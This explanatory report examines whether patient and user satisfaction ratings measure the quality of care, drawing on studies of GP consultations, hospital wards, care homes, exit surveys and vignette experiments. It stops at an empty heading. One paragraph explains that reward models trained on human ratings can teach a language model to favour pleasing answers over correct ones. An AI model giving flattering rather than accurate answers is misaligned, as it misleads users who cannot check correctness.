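# Are user satisfaction ratings valid measures of the quality of care and service interactions?

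## Satisfaction ratings and what it would mean for them to be valid

A satisfaction rating is a person's evaluation of an interaction on a scale, such as "very good" on a hospital questionnaire, four stars for a driver or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Hospitals, clinics, companies and AI developers collect these ratings and treat them as a measure of the interaction's quality. A rating is valid if it reflects what the organizations using it take it to reflect. Its validity therefore depends on which kind of quality they have in mind and how they intend to use the rating.

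In an invented example, a woman sees her general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, about headaches that have lasted a month. The doctor apologises for the wait and is friendly. He asks two questions, talks over her answer to the second, tells her it is nothing to worry about, and prescribes a tablet without explaining what it does or its possible side effects. He never learns that she came because her sister died of a brain tumour. She leaves relieved and, on a feedback form, rates him "very good" at listening, explaining treatments and taking her problems seriously. A physician who teaches consultation skills later watches a film of the consultation and rates the doctor's communication as poor. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, found pairs of ratings like these for real consultations in English practices.

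Her mark may have reflected her relief, the doctor's friendliness, or her reluctance to criticise a man she will need again. She may also have felt listened to, in which case her answer is accurate and the physician with the film was answering a different question.

### Three meanings of interaction quality

The physician judged conduct, which is how far the provider did what the profession expects of a competent member. Conduct covers manners and communication as well as technical choices such as the examination, diagnosis and prescription. Junewicz and Youngner (2015), in *Patient-Satisfaction Surveys on a Scale of 0 to 10*, quote the health-services researcher Avedis Donabedian, who tied the quality of technical care to its expected ability to improve health, given current science. This standard uses expected rather than actual improvement because a sound prescription sometimes fails and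 some patients recover after a careless one.

Quality can also mean how the person experienced the encounter, including whether she felt heard and respected and whether she went home less frightened. She is the authority on this, and a film of the encounter can't prove her wrong. Quality can also mean what the encounter achieved, such as whether the headaches stopped, a customer's refund arrived, or the code a chatbot wrote runs. These results may take months to appear, but the woman filled in her form within minutes.

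A rating can be valid for one of these and worthless for another. The woman's "very good" may accurately record how she experienced the consultation, but be weak evidence about the doctor's conduct and no evidence about whether the tablet was the right one. In their own comparison, Burt and colleagues argue that observers assess how closely a doctor follows best practice, while patients report how the doctor's communication affected them, so the two groups may be measuring "related but distinct constructs". This explains some disagreements without either group being mistaken, but not all of them. The woman's form included an item on how good the doctor was at explaining tests and treatments, which is a question about his conduct, and he had explained nothing.

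The word "satisfied" is no more precise. Junewicz and Youngner, who criticize how hospitals use satisfaction surveys, point out that researchers have never agreed on a definition of patient satisfaction, and they describe quite different reasons for it. Some patients are satisfied because they received necessary care that improved their health. Others got a treatment they wanted but did not need and may suffer from. Still others valued courtesy, clear explanations or convenient parking, and can give the same rating as the first two groups.

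### Ratings and experience reports

One way to get a firmer answer is to ask patients about their experience instead of their satisfaction. *What Is Patient Experience?*, from the United States government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), distinguishes the two. Under its definitions, satisfaction concerns whether care met a patient's expectations, while experience concerns whether, or how often, something happened. Two patients who receive identical care can therefore differ in satisfaction because one expected less.

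An experience report is an answer about whether something happened. HCAHPS, the national survey of American hospital patients, includes questions that call for experience reports and questions that call for satisfaction ratings. One item about new medicines calls for an experience report: how often did hospital staff "describe possible side effects in a way you could understand"? Another calls for a satisfaction rating of the hospital from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). The wording of both items is in *Crosswalk of Updated HCAHPS Survey Questions into Publicly Reported Sub-Measures*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of the survey.

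A patient can misremember whether a nurse mentioned side effects, but an observer in the room could have checked. No observer can check a rating of 7 out of 10, because it depends on the patient's own standard. If the woman with the headaches had been asked whether anyone mentioned side effects, an honest answer would have revealed the omission, which her rating of "very good" did not.

In practice the line between them is blurred. Other HCAHPS items concern how often doctors listened "carefully" or treated the patient with "courtesy and respect". These items are worded as reports but still require a judgement. For this reason, critics and defenders of patient surveys sometimes talk past each other. Junewicz and Youngner call HCAHPS a patient-satisfaction survey throughout, while AHRQ presents the whole family of surveys that includes HCAHPS as measures of experience.

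### The main instruments

That family is CAHPS, the Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems. AHRQ's *About the CAHPS Program and Surveys* dates the programme to 1995. A consortium of research organisations develops the questionnaires, which cover health plans, doctors' practices and hospitals. The questions focus on what patients are best placed to assess, such as communication and ease of access.

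HCAHPS is the hospital version. CMS introduced it in October 2006 and published the first results in March 2008. In the current form, described in CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), a random sample of adult inpatients answers 32 questions between 48 hours and 42 days after leaving hospital. CMS adjusts the results for the mix of patients and for how they answered (by post, telephone or web), turns them into 11 public measures and a set of star ratings, and uses them to help set part of what it pays hospitals. The scores published in April 2026 were based on about 2.32 million completed surveys from 4,349 hospitals, according to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026). CMS intends the scores for comparing hospitals and does not endorse using them to compare wards or individual members of staff.

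The research company Ipsos runs England's GP Patient Survey, which invites a random sample of people aged 16 or over who have been with their practice for at least six months. The 2026 survey received 654,714 responses, a response rate of 22.1%, according to Ipsos' *2026 GP Patient Survey results released* (2026). In Ipsos' *GP Patient Survey 2026* (2026), 45.5% described their overall experience of their practice as "very good", 31.2% as "fairly good", 6.2% as "fairly poor" and 4.2% as "very poor", while 12.9% chose the middle option. Ipsos warns that it did not design the survey to rank practices, because no single metric captures how well a practice performs, but it encourages comparing results with local and national averages.

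The Friends and Family Test, which the English health service launched in 2013, is much looser. Patients originally answered a question about whether they would recommend the service. From April 2020, according to NHS England's *Friends and Family Test*, a question about overall experience replaced it, and patients now answer on a five-point scale from "very good" to "very poor", with a "don't know" option. Anyone who uses a service may respond, by whatever method the provider chooses, and nobody adjusts the results for the kind of patient or treatment. NHS England's *Frequently asked questions* therefore rules out using the results to compare organisations, and treats patients' free-text comments as the most important part of the test.

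Commercial ratings mostly resemble the Friends and Family Test more than HCAHPS. A customer satisfaction score is typically the average answer, or the share of favourable answers, to a single question asked after a call or purchase. Online marketplaces and ride-hailing firms ask for one to five stars. Chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath an answer. In each case, respondents are self-selected, and the company learns very little about what they were judging.

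### Absolute validity, relative validity and reliability

All these numbers are proxies that people measure in place of what they care about. A proxy can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to distinguish three properties.

A rating has absolute validity when the score matches its label, so that "good" indicates a good interaction. The 45.5% of English patients who chose "very good" is a figure that needs little interpretation as a measure of how patients experienced their dealings with the practice. A health minister who cites it as proof that nearly half of patients receive very good care also assumes that the rating has absolute validity as a measure of the practice's conduct, which requires separate evidence.

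Relative validity is a weaker property, which requires only that the scores rank providers or systems correctly, whatever the labels mean. Suppose three doctors average 4.8, 4.6 and 4.4 out of 5, while expert observers judge them good, middling and poor. The 4.4 is misleading because it looks like praise, but a patient who picks the doctor with the highest score still picks the best of the three. A regulator, however, could not tell from these scores whether any of the doctors falls below an acceptable standard. Burt and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They accept patients' scores for comparing doctors if the samples are large enough, but advise against treating a high score in itself as a sign of high performance.

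Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a hospital surveyed a fresh sample of its patients and fell from near the top of the rankings to near the bottom, its first ranking would not be very informative. CMS asks hospitals for at least 300 completed surveys over four quarters because it calculates that this gives a reliability of 0.80 or higher, meaning that at least four fifths of the variation between hospitals' scores comes from lasting differences between them. But reliability doesn't show what those differences are. Hospitals with attractive lobbies might score higher every year, for example, and their scores would be reliable but a poor guide to the quality of their surgery.

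### From the interaction to the use of the score

A rating involves six steps, from the provider's conduct to the organisation's use of the result. First, the provider acts; for example, a doctor doesn't mention the side effects of a treatment. Second, the patient perceives what happened, but she can notice the omission only if she knows there was something to mention. Third, she forms a judgement. Burt and colleagues expect it to draw on far more than the ten-minute consultation, including her past dealings with the doctor and the practice, her own characteristics and the outcome of the visit. Fourth, she chooses one of the available answers, which may be kinder than what she thinks. Fifth, someone averages her answer with those of other patients. Sixth, an organisation uses the average on a public website, in a payment formula or in a staff appraisal. Error can enter at any step, and fixing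 it at one may do nothing for the others. For example, a larger sample makes the average more stable but cannot help patients notice what nobody told them.

Developers of AI systems also use ratings for training. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, or they collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. They use these judgements to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would approve. With paired comparisons, they adjust the reward model until the answers people preferred tend to receive higher numbers. They then have a language model write many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is used in place of people because they could never read so much text. Training on comparisons depends on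 which answer scores higher and by how much, so it requires relative validity between individual answers, where errors can't be reduced by averaging as they can be over hundreds of patients. If people regularly prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, the reward model learns to score pleasing answers higher, and training makes the language model more likely to produce them.

### What patients and users are in a position to judge

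In RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014), Rebecca Anhang Price and Marc Elliott, who helped develop the CAHPS surveys, argue for asking patients about their care. They answer the objection that patients lack medical expertise by saying that the surveys ask about experience rather than technical quality, and that patients are "the best and only source" of information about their own experience. Only the person who has to act on an explanation knows whether it made sense to them. Patients also see things that staff miss. In one comment reproduced by AHRQ, a parent reports that their son left hospital with a medicine that was listed as an allergy in his medical record.

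Junewicz and Youngner argue that patients often cannot judge the technical quality of their care. They accept that a patient can tell whether a broken leg has healed or a pain has gone, but most care addresses chronic or complicated illness, where success and failure are seldom so plain. They object to a question about how often home-care staff seemed informed and up to date, because patients have no means of knowing. They also suspect that people who feel helpless through illness may believe their technical care is better than it is, simply because someone they trust is trying to help. They do not want to abolish the surveys, and they value questions about respect, communication and safety. They also do not claim that doctors would always judge better, because much of medicine still lacks good evidence and physicians may therefore misjudge the technical quality of their own work.

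Both sides would therefore trust the woman with the headaches to report whether her doctor described the side effects and whether she felt respected. They disagree about whether a hospital or a government can use her overall rating, such as a score from 0 to 10 or "very good", to judge the quality of care that she only partly saw. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose or a legal deadline is in a similar position. She can tell whether the answer was clear and courteous, but she usually can't tell whether it was right, because she asked about something she didn't know.

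## Poor consultations that patients rated highly

One way to check a patient's rating is to have someone else judge the same consultation. Burt and colleagues did this in 13 general practices in England. Of the 741 eligible adults who had come to see a doctor, 529 let the researchers film the consultation and rated it straight afterwards. They answered seven questions from the GP Patient Survey, including how good the doctor was at listening, explaining tests and treatments, and giving them enough time. The researchers converted the answers into a score from 0 to 100, with 100 for a patient who ticked "very good" every time and 75 for one who ticked "good" every time.

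Nationally, 94% of patients choose "good" or "very good" for every question about communication in the consultation, so a random selection of films would have included very few unhappy patients. The researchers therefore recruited only practices in the bottom quarter of the national survey for communication, and then picked 56 films. They chose the 28 with the lowest patient scores, all of which had at least one answer below "good", and drew the other 28 at random from consultations in which every answer was "good" or "very good". No doctor appears in more than two films.

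Four doctors with experience of teaching communication skills watched all 56 filmed consultations and scored them on the Global Consultation Rating Scale. The scale covers 12 aspects of a consultation, such as gathering information, building the relationship and reaching a shared understanding, and gives a total from 0 to 10. It is based on the Calgary-Cambridge guide, which medical teachers use widely, so a high score means that the doctor did what communication training teaches. The researchers averaged the four doctors' scores for each film.

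The median score was 91 out of 100 from the patients and 4.3 out of 10 from the trained raters. Twenty-one of the 56 patients gave full marks, while the raters' highest score for any film was 6.8. This gap alone means little, because the two scales differ and the study did not establish that a score of 4.3 is unacceptable. The correlation between the two sets of scores matters more, and it was weak at .29, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that the two sets share about 8% of their variation. The p-value was .054, meaning that if the scores were unrelated, about one sample in twenty would show a correlation at least this strong. Correcting for unreliability in the ratings raises the correlation only to .33.

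The relationship was also lopsided. Burt and colleagues divided the films into thirds by the raters' scores and counted the high and low patient scores in each third.

| Trained raters' score | Patients scoring below 75 | Patients scoring 75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third (19 films) | 11 | 8 |
| Middle third (19 films) | 4 | 15 |
| Highest third (18 films) | 3 | 15 |

Patients usually thought well of a consultation when the raters did. They were split on the 19 consultations in the raters' lowest third, and 8 of them still gave a score of 75 or more. This lowest third included 11 of the 18 consultations that patients scored low and 8 of the 38 that they scored high. A low score from a patient was therefore a fairly good warning of communication that professionals would also criticise, but a high score was only mild reassurance.

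The numbers are so small that a few patients answering differently would have changed the result. The researchers deliberately included many dissatisfied patients, so 8 in 19 probably understates how often a consultation judged poor gets a high score in ordinary practice, where nearly everyone gives high scores. However, the doctors who agreed to take part may have been the more confident communicators, which would have narrowed the range of quality in the filmed consultations and weakened the correlation. Earlier studies that compared examiners' ratings of trainee GPs with patients' ratings found either a weak-to-moderate association or, in a study with a sample of only 19, no evidence of one.

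### How far to trust the trained raters

Burt and colleagues say they do not regard the four doctors as more competent judges of communication than patients, so the doctors' scores cannot be used to determine whether the patients' ratings were correct.

The raters also disagreed a good deal with one another. Even after allowing for some raters marking harder than others, the variance between raters scoring the same film (1.18) was larger than the variance between films (1.01). A single rater's scores would therefore have a reliability of about 0.46, so more than half of their variation would not reflect real differences between consultations. Averaging four raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.77, but some of the disagreement between patients and raters still comes from error in the raters' scores.

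The raters also knew nothing about the patient's past dealings with the doctor beyond what the film showed. A doctor who seems to skip an important question may have asked it a month earlier, and an abrupt manner may be a running joke between a doctor and patient who have known each other for years.

The eight high scores in the lowest third could have come from patients whom the consultation suited, or from patients who noticed the same faults as the raters but gave high marks anyway. A completed questionnaire looks the same in both cases, so the researchers needed to talk to patients.

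### Patients who watched their own consultations

In *Investigating the meaning of ‘good’ or ‘very good’ patient evaluations of care* (2017), part of the same research programme, Burt, Newbould and colleagues interviewed 50 patients who had between them seen 32 doctors in 12 practices. Each patient had answered the same seven questions immediately after the consultation. In an interview up to four weeks later, the patient watched the film of the consultation and discussed the seven aspects of care. For each aspect, the interviewer first asked how the doctor had handled it in that consultation. Two GPs who did not know the patient's original answers then classified the replies to this first question as positive, neutral or negative.

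On the day of the consultation, none of the 50 patients rated anything "poor" or "very poor". About 64% of their ratings were "very good" and 29% were "good". In the interviews, 84.6% of their statements about aspects they had rated "very good" were positive, 10.3% neutral and 5.1% negative. For aspects they had rated "good", only 41.9% were positive, 39.2% neutral and 18.9% negative. One patient who had rated listening "good" or "very good" told the interviewer, "No, he didn't listen to me."

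"Very good" therefore usually meant a positive experience, while "good" could mean anything from contentment to complaint. Adding the two together hides this difference. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, was then using the percentage of patients who answered either "good" or "very good" as an indicator for each practice, though it did at least compare practices with one another. Burt and colleagues point out that HCAHPS results separate the top answer, "always", from "usually".

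Watching the film may have prompted some of the criticism. A patient who left the surgery relieved might still be ill three weeks later and, with a researcher listening, find fault with something that had seemed fine at the time. Burt and colleagues acknowledge that later appointments and the course of an illness can change a patient's view, and that patients occasionally re-evaluated their consultation during the interview.

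However, the same patients, under the same conditions, criticised the aspects they had rated "very good" much less often. If watching the film were enough to make people critical, it should have affected both kinds of rating. The interviewers also gave patients their completed questionnaires, which would tend to encourage them to stay consistent with their ratings. A lukewarm impression may still turn into a complaint more easily than a warm one.

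Even after watching the film, only 7 of the 50 patients said anything negative about any of the seven aspects. Those 7 made all 22 negative statements, so the 18.9% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7% to 43.3%.

Neutral and negative statements were most common for asking about symptoms and for explaining tests and treatments. Burt and colleagues suggest that patients may find these more clinical aspects especially hard to judge.

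### Ceiling effect or inhibition

Burt and colleagues consider two explanations for the high patient scores in the 2016 study. One is a ceiling effect, in which so many answers are at the top of the scale that it cannot separate good from excellent. A patient who thought one doctor good and another outstanding could only tick "very good" for both, because the questionnaire offered no "excellent". The trained raters mostly used the middle of their scale, so they had room to score higher or lower. On this account, patients did think better of these consultations than the raters did, but the available answers hid differences among their most favourable opinions.

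The other mechanism is inhibition, where patients recognise poor communication but do not feel able to rate it poorly, perhaps because they depend on the doctor. The inhibition must be stronger in some patients than in others, since 11 of the 19 patients in the raters' lowest third gave scores below 75.

Burt and colleagues think inhibition is the more plausible explanation, although they say their study cannot show how much each mechanism contributes. They rely partly on earlier interviews in which patients excused poor care instead of reporting it. The pattern of scores also fits inhibition better. A ceiling can explain why 21 patients gave exactly 100, and why the best consultations did not stand out from good ones. But a ceiling only limits how high scores can go, so it cannot explain why someone who thought the communication was poor would rate it "very good".

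However, patients can hold back criticism only if they noticed that something was wrong. The woman with the headaches may have had no complaint, in which case encouraging her to be frank would not change her rating.

The interviews give some support to the idea that patients hold back criticism on questionnaires. Seven patients voiced criticism that their ratings had not conveyed, as one would expect if people speak more freely to a researcher than they write on a form. It is harder to interpret why the other 43 did not, because some may have been content and others may still have been polite. In the 2017 paper, Burt and colleagues also suggest that some patients may struggle to evaluate care that is less than very good. The many neutral statements about aspects rated "good" fit this suggestion better than they fit suppressed complaint.

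### Hospital wards and care homes

A GP's patient goes home after the consultation. Someone in a hospital bed or a nursing home may depend on the same staff for food, washing and help to the toilet, so one would expect any reluctance to criticise to be stronger there. Researchers have studied these settings with the Quality of Interactions Schedule (QuIS). An observer on the ward records each interaction between staff and a patient and assigns it to one of five categories:

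- positive social, which is mainly friendly conversation and companionship
- positive care, which takes place during the appropriate delivery of physical care
- neutral, which is brief and indifferent
- negative protective, in which staff keep someone safe or provide care but give no explanation or reassurance, or disregard the person's dignity
- negative restrictive, in which staff obstruct a person without good reason or ignore them

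The schedule rates the social side of an interaction, such as whether staff acknowledge the patient as a person. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS as an assessment of the quality* makes clear that the schedule does not cover whether the care is adequate. An observer could therefore give a high rating to a cheerful nurse who gave the patient the wrong tablets.

*Reliability, feasibility, and validity of the quality of interactions schedule (QuIS)* (McLean, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) compared patients' and observers' ratings of the same interactions on three wards in England. Within an hour of each observation session, researchers asked patients whether they remembered each interaction and, if so, whether it had been positive, neutral or negative. Seventeen patients rated 155 interactions. They rated 84% as positive, while observers rated 77% as positive.

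The two sides agreed on 79% of the interactions, but they would have agreed on about 67% by chance, because both rated most interactions positive. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Here it was 0.40, which McLean and colleagues describe as fair. Trained observers also fell well short of perfect agreement, with a kappa of 0.62 between pairs using the same three categories.

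As with the GP consultations, patients tended to be more generous than observers. Of the 35 interactions that observers called neutral or negative, patients called 18 positive. Of the seven that observers called negative, patients called one negative, four neutral and two positive. Seven interactions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and some disagreements went the other way. Of the six interactions that patients called negative, observers called two positive and three neutral.

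Some of the gap may arise because the observers were trained to take the patient's perspective but not to make allowances for staff. Patients may well make allowances, for instance when a nurse is curt because she is looking after too many people, and so could rate the same curtness differently from an observer.

Patients' ratings of their care as a whole were less closely related to what observers recorded. Eighteen of McLean and colleagues' patients completed part of a questionnaire about emotional care. Their scores tended to be higher when observers had rated more of their interactions as positive (r = .42), but with so few patients this could be chance (p = .086). The item about whether staff really listened showed no sign of a relationship.

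Gould, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) used QuIS on a larger scale in *Compassionate care intervention for hospital nursing teams caring for older people*, which tested a training programme on six English wards. In 240 hours, observers recorded 3,109 interactions and rated about three quarters of them as positive and one in ten as negative. Patients on these wards gave an average score of about 49 out of 66 on the emotional-care questionnaire. Their scores averaged about 2.5 out of 3 for feeling secure, but only about 1.7 for feeling connected to staff.

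The observations and questionnaires came from different groups of patients, so they do not show whether individual patients agreed with observers. Patients with cognitive impairment were underrepresented in the ratings, making up 25% of observed patients but only 12% of those who completed questionnaires. An observer can record how staff treat a confused patient who could not answer a questionnaire. Gould and colleagues note that such patients appear more prone to negative experiences in hospital. An average rating can therefore be too favourable even if everyone who responds is candid.

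Relatives can describe some of this missing experience. For *Why are family carers of people with dementia dissatisfied with general hospital*, Jurgens, Clissett and colleagues (2012) interviewed 35 family carers of confused older patients at a large English hospital and found that the carers' experience of its care was often negative. So few interviews cannot establish how common such experiences were, but they describe what a survey of patients well enough to respond would largely miss.

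Relatives' ratings can also help distinguish better wards from worse ones. *Leadership, staffing and quality of care in nursing homes* (Havig, Skogstad and colleagues, 2011) compared quality ratings of 40 Norwegian nursing-home wards from 378 relatives, 444 employees and one of the researchers, who spent 900 hours observing the wards. Relatives and the observer gave lower ratings to wards with a higher proportion of unlicensed staff, but the employees did not. Relatives therefore seem to have noticed a difference that the employees' ratings did not show. The evidence is weaker because the same researcher observed the wards and interviewed the relatives by telephone.

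Residents' ratings are also somewhat related to outside assessments. Kwon and Bowblis (2023), in *How Is the Nursing Home Quality of Care Aligned with the Quality*, studied 701 nursing homes in Ohio. Homes with more satisfied residents were more likely to have four or five stars in the federal government's rating system, though the match was imperfect. A review, *Standards and quality of care for older persons in long term care*, describes an Israeli study in which residents of good units were more satisfied than residents of poor ones. Both findings are evidence that residents' ratings can help distinguish better care from worse, but not that a high rating means the care is good.

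### Exit surveys in Malawi and Ethiopia

Patients also depend heavily on staff where they have few other places to get treatment. Agyeman-Duah, Theurer and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the barriers to setting up a healthcare quality improvement process*, studied the medical department of Kamuzu Central Hospital in Malawi, which serves a region of about five million people. Of the 98 outpatients they interviewed leaving the consulting rooms, 59% rated their satisfaction "very good", 40% "good" and 1% "poor". Yet managers saw the department as the hospital's weakest for quality of care, and staff and other interviewees mentioned shortages, poor attitudes and absenteeism.

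The researchers also asked the outpatients to identify the department's main problem, and 41% of the 82 who answered chose "staff performance". The form of the question partly explains the contrast with the 99% who rated their care favourably. Patients could choose from only three answers ("staff performance", "patient focus" and "other areas"), none of which let them say there was no problem. A patient could sincerely rate the care as good and still think that staff performance most needed improvement. When the researchers asked what patients liked, 45% of the 95 who answered chose staff performance.

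The 41% shows that people who gave favourable ratings still had criticisms, which they expressed when asked directly about problems. It does not measure how many patients had poor interactions.

Patients' reports of their experiences in the same interviews are more specific than their ratings. Almost 98% said that staff had treated them with respect, which is consistent with the high ratings. However, 21% said that nobody had told them the implications of their treatment, and 30% that nobody had told them how to stay healthier. Of the 78 who answered a question about whether they had a chance to ask questions, 37% said no. The overall satisfaction figure did not show these omissions. Agyeman-Duah and colleagues suggest that patients may not have known what to expect, or may have feared worse care if they complained.

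Patients do not always give such high ratings where resources are scarce. For *Determinants of satisfaction with health care provider interactions at health centres* (2010), Birhanu, Assefa and colleagues interviewed 768 outpatients at six government health centres in central Ethiopia, where consultations averaged just over six minutes. Only 9.9% of the patients were highly satisfied. Another 52.7% were moderately satisfied, 27% were dissatisfied, and the rest were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied.

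Satisfaction also varied with what patients said had happened. The 53% who said the provider had told them the name of their illness were more satisfied than the others after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Patients who reported a thorough examination and good eye contact were also more satisfied. Patients' answers on the interaction explained about 52% of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 4% for characteristics such as age, sex and education. If patients had given a polite answer whatever happened, their ratings would not have followed their accounts of the visit so closely.

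This is evidence that the ratings reflected how patients experienced the visit, but it is weaker evidence of how the providers behaved. The same patients supplied both the ratings and the descriptions, and someone who left in a good mood may have remembered the whole visit more favourably. Apart from timing the consultations, the researchers had no independent record of what took place. Oddly, patients who rated the provider "very good" at putting them at ease were less satisfied than those who chose "good", and the paper does not explain why.

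The two surveys cannot show why the Ethiopian patients were more critical than the Malawian ones. The Ethiopian patients may have received worse care, or the wording of their survey may have made criticism easier. It asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I am totally satisfied with the visit", and a mildly disappointed patient can disagree with that without calling anyone's work poor. Birhanu and colleagues suspect that even their results are too favourable, because patients may feel more satisfied immediately after a consultation than they do later.

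## Why people give good marks to poor treatment

Burt and colleagues could not tell whether patients who gave high scores to consultations that others had rated poorly thought well of them or withheld criticism. Patients may judge poor treatment generously because of what they expected, whom they blame or what they remember. They may also judge it harshly but give a kinder answer because of the question's wording or because they fear the consequences.

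### Low expectations

Many researchers treat satisfaction as the gap between what a person received and what she expected. In its simplest form:

satisfaction = perceived performance − expectation

Suppose two patients, Grace and Martin, see the same nurse on the same morning. Each gets a hurried ten minutes and perceives the care as 5 out of 10. Grace expected a 3 because her last clinic often ran out of medicines and sent her home. Martin expected an 8 because he used to see a private doctor. The model subtracts expectation from perception, which gives +2 for Grace and −3 for Martin, so she ticks "good" and he ticks "poor".

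The model also predicts that ratings can return to their old level after care improves. If the clinic improves to a 7, Grace's satisfaction rises to +4, but once she gets used to the better care and expects a 5, it falls back to +2. The clinic could also raise its ratings without improving its care, by persuading Martin to expect less.

"Expectation" can mean what a patient thinks will happen or what she thinks ought to happen. A patient may predict a three-hour wait and still think it unacceptable. Junewicz and Youngner quote the researcher Brian Williams, who argued that satisfaction depends mainly on negative expectations, so patients are satisfied unless something happens that they thought would not or should not happen. They also quote David Owens and Claire Batchelor, who suggested that where satisfaction is generally high, patients may have low expectations or none. Patients with no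 expectations have nothing to compare their care against, so a rating of "good" may mean only that nothing alarming happened.

### The same visit, rated by thousands of people

Researchers can separate expectations from treatment by asking people to rate the same vignette, a short description of an invented patient's visit. Differences between the ratings must then come from the raters. Nobody depends on the invented doctor or owes her gratitude, so those motives cannot explain a high mark.

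In *Expectations of healthcare quality*, Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues (2019) showed vignettes to 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries, among them China, India, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria. Everyone read one about a man who visits a clinic for high blood pressure. The nurse is courteous and changes his medicine, but does not measure his blood pressure or ask about his symptoms. On a scale of "poor", "fair", "good", "very good" and "excellent", 53% of respondents rated this care "good" or better.

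Each person might also see one of three other vignettes. In one, nobody examines a man who has hurt his arm in an accident, and 55% rated his care "good" or better. The other two replaced the technical failings in the blood-pressure and accident visits with poor communication or disrespectful treatment, and 54% and 57% rated the care "good" or better. Roder-DeWan and colleagues conclude that most internet users in these countries expect little of health care. They argue that ignorance of medicine cannot be the main reason for the good ratings, because people rated the visits with bad manners just as highly, and recognising bad manners takes no medical knowledge.

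Random clicking could also explain why the four results were so similar. Three of the five answers counted as "good" or better, so someone clicking at random would pick one of them 60% of the time. The researchers tried to guard against this by keeping the survey short and varying the order of the answers. But they left out a vignette describing good care because they worried about overloading respondents, so we can't tell how many would have rated good care higher. Only 31% of the 57,786 people who agreed to take the survey completed the relevant questions.

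The differences in who gave high ratings can also be explained in more than one way. The study reports odds ratios, which compare two groups' odds of rating the poor visit "good" or better, after adjusting for the other factors. The odds were 2.22 times as high for people with no formal schooling as for university graduates. They were 1.47 times as high for people who had experienced discrimination from health staff as for those who had not, which would be expected if bad treatment leads people to expect more bad treatment. The largest ratio by far was 5.19, for people who called their own health "excellent" compared with people who called it "poor". If 40% of those in poor health had rated the visit "good" or better, that ratio would mean about 78% of those in excellent health did.

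Roder-DeWan and colleagues suggest that healthy people need less from a clinic and may have a more positive outlook. However, respondents rated both their own health and the vignettes on the same five-point scale, from "excellent" to "poor". Someone who habitually chooses favourable words would call both their health and the nurse excellent, whatever they expected of nurses. Some of what the researchers counted as low expectations may therefore reflect this habit.

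Far fewer people rated poor care as good in a newer study, *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries* (Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues, 2026). Interviewers mostly telephoned people at random, but the researchers used web panels in South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 18,312 respondents, who had all used health care in the past year, rated two vignettes about a family doctor, one describing poor care and the other adequate care. Nearly 84% rated the poor visit "poor", 8.5% rated it "fair", and under 8% rated it "good" or better, compared with 53% in the 2019 study.

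Seven countries appear in both studies, so the choice of countries cannot account for much of the gap. Lewis and colleagues attribute it to the design of their vignettes, their nationally representative samples and their inclusion of people with less education and income. But in both studies, less educated people were more likely to approve of poor care, so including more of them should have raised the figure. The gap is more likely due to how the vignettes were worded and how closely people followed them, so the 53% is weak evidence of how many people accept bad treatment.

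Expectations still varied greatly between countries in the newer study. The share of people who rated the poor visit "fair" or better ran from 6.3% in the United Kingdom to 41.1% in South Korea, with India at 31.2%. Lewis and colleagues suggest that short visits centred on medication may suit South Korean patients. National health spending correlated only weakly with these shares (r = −.15). People who had waited an hour or more at their last appointment had 1.25 times the odds of accepting the poor visit, perhaps because they had got used to poor service.

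Most respondents judged the adequate visit more strictly than the researchers did. Lewis and colleagues considered "very good" and "excellent" the fitting answers, but 64.4% of people rated it lower. They interpret this as a sign of high expectations, but a third of all respondents chose "good", which is a reasonable word for adequate care. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may have marked the doctor in that vignette down for not prescribing medicine, because they see a prescription as the sign of a successful visit.

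Only 5.7% of respondents were lenient about both visits. Another 10.5% rated the poor visit "fair" or better but the adequate one no higher than "good". Some of them may have ranked the two sensibly, as "fair" and "good", and others may have reacted to a single cue, such as the prescription the patient received in the poor visit. In most of these countries, the great majority of people could recognise a bad visit when it happened to someone else. Low expectations therefore explain only part of the high ratings patients give to poor care.

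### Duty and blame

People may be more forgiving about their own visits. For *The meaning of patient satisfaction*, Williams, Coyle and Healy (1998) interviewed users of mental health services at length, without a fixed list of questions, to find out whether and how they evaluated the services. In their account, a bad experience lowers a patient's rating only if she thinks the provider had a duty to do better and was to blame for failing.

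Suppose a community nurse misses a home visit, and the patient spends the day alone and frightened. The patient may think home visits are a kindness the service offers when it can, so the nurse had no duty to come. Or she may think he did owe her the visit but was not to blame for missing it, because he has forty other patients and a manager who will not hire help. In both cases she can describe a miserable day to an interviewer and still mark the service "good" on a form. She will mark it down only if she thinks the nurse owed her the visit and could have come.

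A patient who rates care in this way is judging whether the provider was to blame. The rating may be fair to the nurse, but it will badly mislead a manager who reads it as a description of what the patient experienced. Burt and colleagues cite this work as one reason to think that patients hold back criticism. They say the mental health patients often avoided negative scores and made allowances for poor care by considering what staff were obliged to do and what was their fault. The same allowances would explain how a patient could notice every fault that the trained doctors saw in a filmed consultation and still give high marks.

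The account also suggests that a hospital may learn little by asking patients to be candid. Promising the nurse's patient anonymity would not change her answer, because she has sincerely concluded that he did all right in the circumstances. She would report the missed visit if asked whether the nurse came on the day he had arranged, because she could answer without accusing anyone.

Whom clients blame also affects how they rate their lawyers. Melville, Stephen and colleagues, in *He did everything he possibly could for me…*, interviewed people who had brought medical malpractice claims and analysed the legal files to find out why clients report such high satisfaction with their lawyers when other research finds that lawyers often put their own interests first. They found that lawyers are highly successful at deflecting clients' dissatisfaction onto other people. The lawyer is usually the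 client's main source of information about who caused a delay, so he has considerable influence over his own rating.

### Dependence and liking

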